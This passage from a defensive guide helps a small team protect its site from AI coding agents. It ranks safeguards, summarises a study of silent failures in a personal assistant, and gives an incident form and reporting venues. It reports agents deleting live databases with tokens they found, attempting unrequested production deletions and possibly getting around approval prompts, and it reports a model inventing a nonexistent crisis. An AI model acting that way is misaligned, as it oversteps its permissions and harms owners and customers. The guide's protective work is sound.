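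A drill can do damage if the restored system is still connected to the real one. Hochstein reports that in November 2026, services at a disaster recovery site of Workday, a payroll software provider, unexpectedly wrote to production databases. The owners should give the test website no production credentials and remove its keys for email and payments. Otherwise it might send every student a reminder about a cancelled lesson. They should also delete the restored database after the drill, because it contains real people's phone numbers.

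### Which safeguards come first

The cases suggest six safeguards for a team of this size. The table ranks them by the harm they would prevent and gives a rough estimate of the hours each would take for a system as simple as the music site's.

| Rank | Safeguard | Harm it prevents or limits | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backups under another account | Permanent loss of data, whatever deletes it | 3, plus drills |
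| 2 | Access-rule tests for AI-written apps | Strangers reading or changing customers' data | 2 |
| 3 | No production write access by default | An agent changing or deleting live data | 2 |
| 4 | Separate credentials for the agent | An agent using everything its owner is allowed to do | 1 |
| 5 | Enforced confirmation for irreversible actions | Loss of a whole database or its backups | ½ for the host's own settings |
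| 6 | Logs the agent cannot edit | None directly, but the team can find out what happened | 2 |

Backups come first because they help after almost any deletion, even an unforeseen one. They don't help once a stranger has copied the customer list, so access-rule tests come second. A team whose app holds medical records should put those tests first, and a team without a public app can skip them.

The owners already know how to test access rules by hand with two made-up teachers. They can also have a script do it before every release. The script logs in as one teacher, requests the other's bookings, and blocks the release if it receives any. An AI model can write the script, but an owner has to decide who should see what.

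Separate credentials rank below the ban on write access because they prevent little by themselves, but the team has to create them first. If the agent uses an owner's login, nobody can take away its write access without taking away the owner's too. Once it has its own database account, an owner can log in with that account and try this command:

```sql
DELETE FROM bookings WHERE false;
```

No booking meets the condition "false", so the command deletes nothing even if the database allows deletion. If the reply is "Permission denied", the safeguard works. If the reply is "DELETE 0", the agent could have deleted every booking.

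A team with only half an hour should start with deletion protection, because many hosts offer it as a setting. It ranks fifth because it usually prevents only the deletion of the whole database. An agent with write access can still empty every table, as happened at Replit.

Logs come last because they don't stop anything, but the team should still include them. The owners can send them to the second account with the same kind of add-only credential they use for backups.

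### Turning lessons into automatic checks

A fix can later be undone. For example, an owner might turn off deletion protection to remove an old database and forget to turn it back on. A program that checks the setting every night would catch this.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to turn every lesson into such a check. Wu runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. The assistant is built on OpenClaw, the agent that the tampered Cline release installed, and has about 40 scheduled jobs. Some of these jobs collect material, have a language model summarise it and send the result to Wu's phone.

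Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that the system's automatic monitoring had missed. In one, a malformed character caused an error, and the error messages got into the material for a summary. The model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist, and the system delivered it as a routine digest.

Wu wrote a postmortem for each failure with the help of Claude, which also helps build and maintain the system. Each postmortem had to identify what triggered the failure, what made it spread and what hid it. Wu and Claude then turned the lessons into rules and automatic checks. By June there were 827 of these checks and 4,286 ordinary software tests.

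Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks that existed beforehand would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would fully or largely block a repeat of 13. Wu concludes that such checks prevent old failures from returning but don't predict new ones.

That is probably right, but the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu included only failures that had got past the automatic monitoring, so the sample excludes any failure that a check prevented. The 13 is also a judgement by the people who wrote the checks, not a count of repeats the checks stopped.

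Across the study's 22 incidents, errors failed to reach a human in a usable form at least 28 times, in a different way each time. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line of code in one program, the same line was missing from eight others because an automatic tool had introduced the same mistake there. Every recorded repeat came after a mistake had been fixed in only one place. Once Wu had written a check that searched the whole system for a type of mistake, that type did not recur before the study ended, though some of the checks were only weeks old by then.

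The checks could also fail. For months, 67 of them did nothing because their code was in a field that the checking program didn't read, and the program counted them all as passed. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which didn't detect it. Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because macOS was blocking access. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. The first restore drill would have revealed the problem.

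People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd. Wu now spends half an hour a week using the product without changing any code. Wu also tries to remove an old mechanism before adding a new one, because a tool meant to keep settings consistent had caused three incidents.

This evidence comes from one system and one owner, who may be unusually attentive. Wu and Claude classified the failures themselves, and Claude drafted the paper. Failures that nobody had noticed by June are missing. The sample includes only silent failures, so it provides little evidence about sudden deletions, which owners tend to notice quickly. Wu has published all 22 postmortems, so outsiders can at least check the counts and dispute the classifications.

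The music site needs far fewer than 827 checks. Three would cover a lot: that deletion protection is on, that the newest copy in the second account is less than 26 hours old and about the usual size, and that a visitor who hasn't logged in receives no booking data. The owners should make each check fail once on purpose to see whether it raises an alarm. The program should also send a short message every morning when all three pass, so the owners notice if it stops running.

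### A form for the team's own incidents

The owners should also write down their own near misses while they still remember the details and have the logs. This form fits on a page, and its example is a delete command that the database refused.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Date, time, writer | December 3, 10:42, one of the owners |
| Incident or near miss | Near miss |
| Summary | The agent tried to delete 61 bookings from production, and the database refused |
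| The request, word for word | "Remove the duplicate bookings from the test calendar" |
| What the agent did, with times | 10:39 listed the databases; 10:41 sent the delete command; 10:42 reported the error |
| Agent, model version, approval settings | Copied from the agent's settings page |
| Tools and credential, and what they allow | Database command line, with a read-only login for production |
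| Text from outsiders that the agent had read | None |
| Who noticed, how, and how long it took | An owner, from the agent's summary, after 20 minutes |
| Harm to people, data lost, hours of outage | None |
| What stopped it, or should have | The read-only login |
| Recovery time, and data still missing | Not applicable |
| Change, person responsible, date | Give the two databases clearly different names, by December 5 |
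| Test of the change | Ten runs of the same request with made-up data; the agent chose the test database each time |
| Whom the team has to notify | Nobody |

Several of the fields are based on what Ezell and colleagues say investigators need. Wu argues that a report should also record who noticed the failure and how long that took.

#### What to remove before sharing it

The team should remove credentials from the log first, and revoke any that appeared in it, even those it has blanked out. Crane's post is a good model because it shows the whole delete command but replaces the token with a placeholder and shortens the disk's identifier.

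The team should next remove personal details from the report. ServiceNow's *Report an AI case form*, a guide to anonymous reporting inside companies, warns against including anything that could identify someone directly or indirectly. A description such as "the only harp teacher in Dover" is harder to search for than a name, phone number or email address, but identifies a person just as well. The team should also remove customers' messages and withhold any flaw that it or a supplier hasn't yet fixed. It should keep the model version, the order of events and the description of the tools, because other teams can't learn much without them.

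#### Where to send it

The AI Incident Database is the obvious place to report an incident that caused real harm. It requires a publicly accessible source, so the owners would first have to publish their account, for instance as a blog post, and then submit the link. The database would probably reject the refused delete, because *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, and usually excludes cases in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed. These rules keep the database manageable but leave out evidence of which safeguards work. If somebody else has already reported the incident, the team can add its own version through a separate form, described in the database's *Introducing AI Incident Responses*.

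Enkrypt AI's registry requires a source and a sentence about what the agent did, and it can include near misses.

Owners who don't want to publish anything can use the incident-sharing site run by MITRE, the non-profit that also assigns CVE numbers. Anyone can submit a report, and a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. The submission form is long, with 15 required fields according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), which compares 12 reporting systems. Only 3 of the 12 let the reporter stay anonymous.

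If the fault seems to lie in the AI product, the supplier needs to know, because other customers may have it too. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents a single form, with six required fields, meant to send reports to developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. At its launch in July, the form was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, but the team can download the finished report and send it to the supplier directly.

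In August 2026 a coalition that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential reporting system modelled on NASA's for aviation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would send a first report within four business days and describe their fixes within 90 days, without formal legal protection for what they disclose. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a request for comments. SAFE's main categories cover agents that get into other companies' systems or expose confidential information, so a team that loses only its own data might have nothing to report. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the proposal includes publishing ready-made tests and configurations, which such a team could still use.

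### Where the method is weak

A team that studies past incidents may prepare only for those incidents. Wu's results suggest this risk is real, since 12 of the 15 failures were of a kind that no existing check covered. Reports are more useful if the team adopts general safeguards rather than rules against the exact event reported. A rule against deleting disks at Railway would protect the owners from one event, whereas a backup in another account would also protect them from a faulty script, theft or a tired owner's mistake. The owners should also sometimes use their site as a teacher would, which may reveal problems that no report mentions.

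Another weakness is that the people who write incident reports often have something to sell or defend. Abdelwahab explains Railway's part in the deletion and then promotes the company's built-in agent, command-line program, connector and instructions for other companies' agents. The changes Crane calls necessary are all for suppliers to make. The owners can mostly avoid taking sides. Crane and Railway agree that the agent found a token on the customer's machine and that the deletion took effect at once, which is enough to suggest a test. A team with another host doesn't need to know whether Railway's customers could have created a narrower token, because it can test its own host. The team should also test any product that a report recommends, but first ask whether a free setting would do the job.

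Approval fatigue is the most serious objection to confirmations. People who have to approve hundreds of commands stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often, though they also interrupt the agent more often.

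The owners should require confirmation only for the few actions they can't undo, such as deleting a backup, refunding payments or emailing every student. The host or the payment service should enforce this requirement, because an agent may find a way around a prompt in its own software. The message should describe the result, such as "This will email 212 students", not just the command. Everything else can run without a prompt if the agent's permissions are narrow and the backups work.

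### What a checklist does better

A general security checklist covers dangers that seldom appear in reports about AI agents. The nine outages Hochstein collected from one week included a faulty software patch, an ordinary bug at a bank, and a network overload possibly caused by a new router. According to the reporting he collected, none was a cyberattack, and he doesn't attribute any of them to an AI agent. A team that read only about agents would learn nothing from these outages, and might also neglect two-step login, software updates and former colleagues' accounts.

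A checklist is also better for a team that is just starting, because it gives them a complete list on the first day. A team that reviews one incident report a month might take a year to reach something basic. Customers and insurers also often want answers to a standard list, and a collection of worked examples won't satisfy them.

The owners should go through a short checklist when they set up the site and again every year, and use the monthly hour to check whether their answers are true. For example, "Do you have backups?" is on almost every checklist, and the owners would have ticked it in December.
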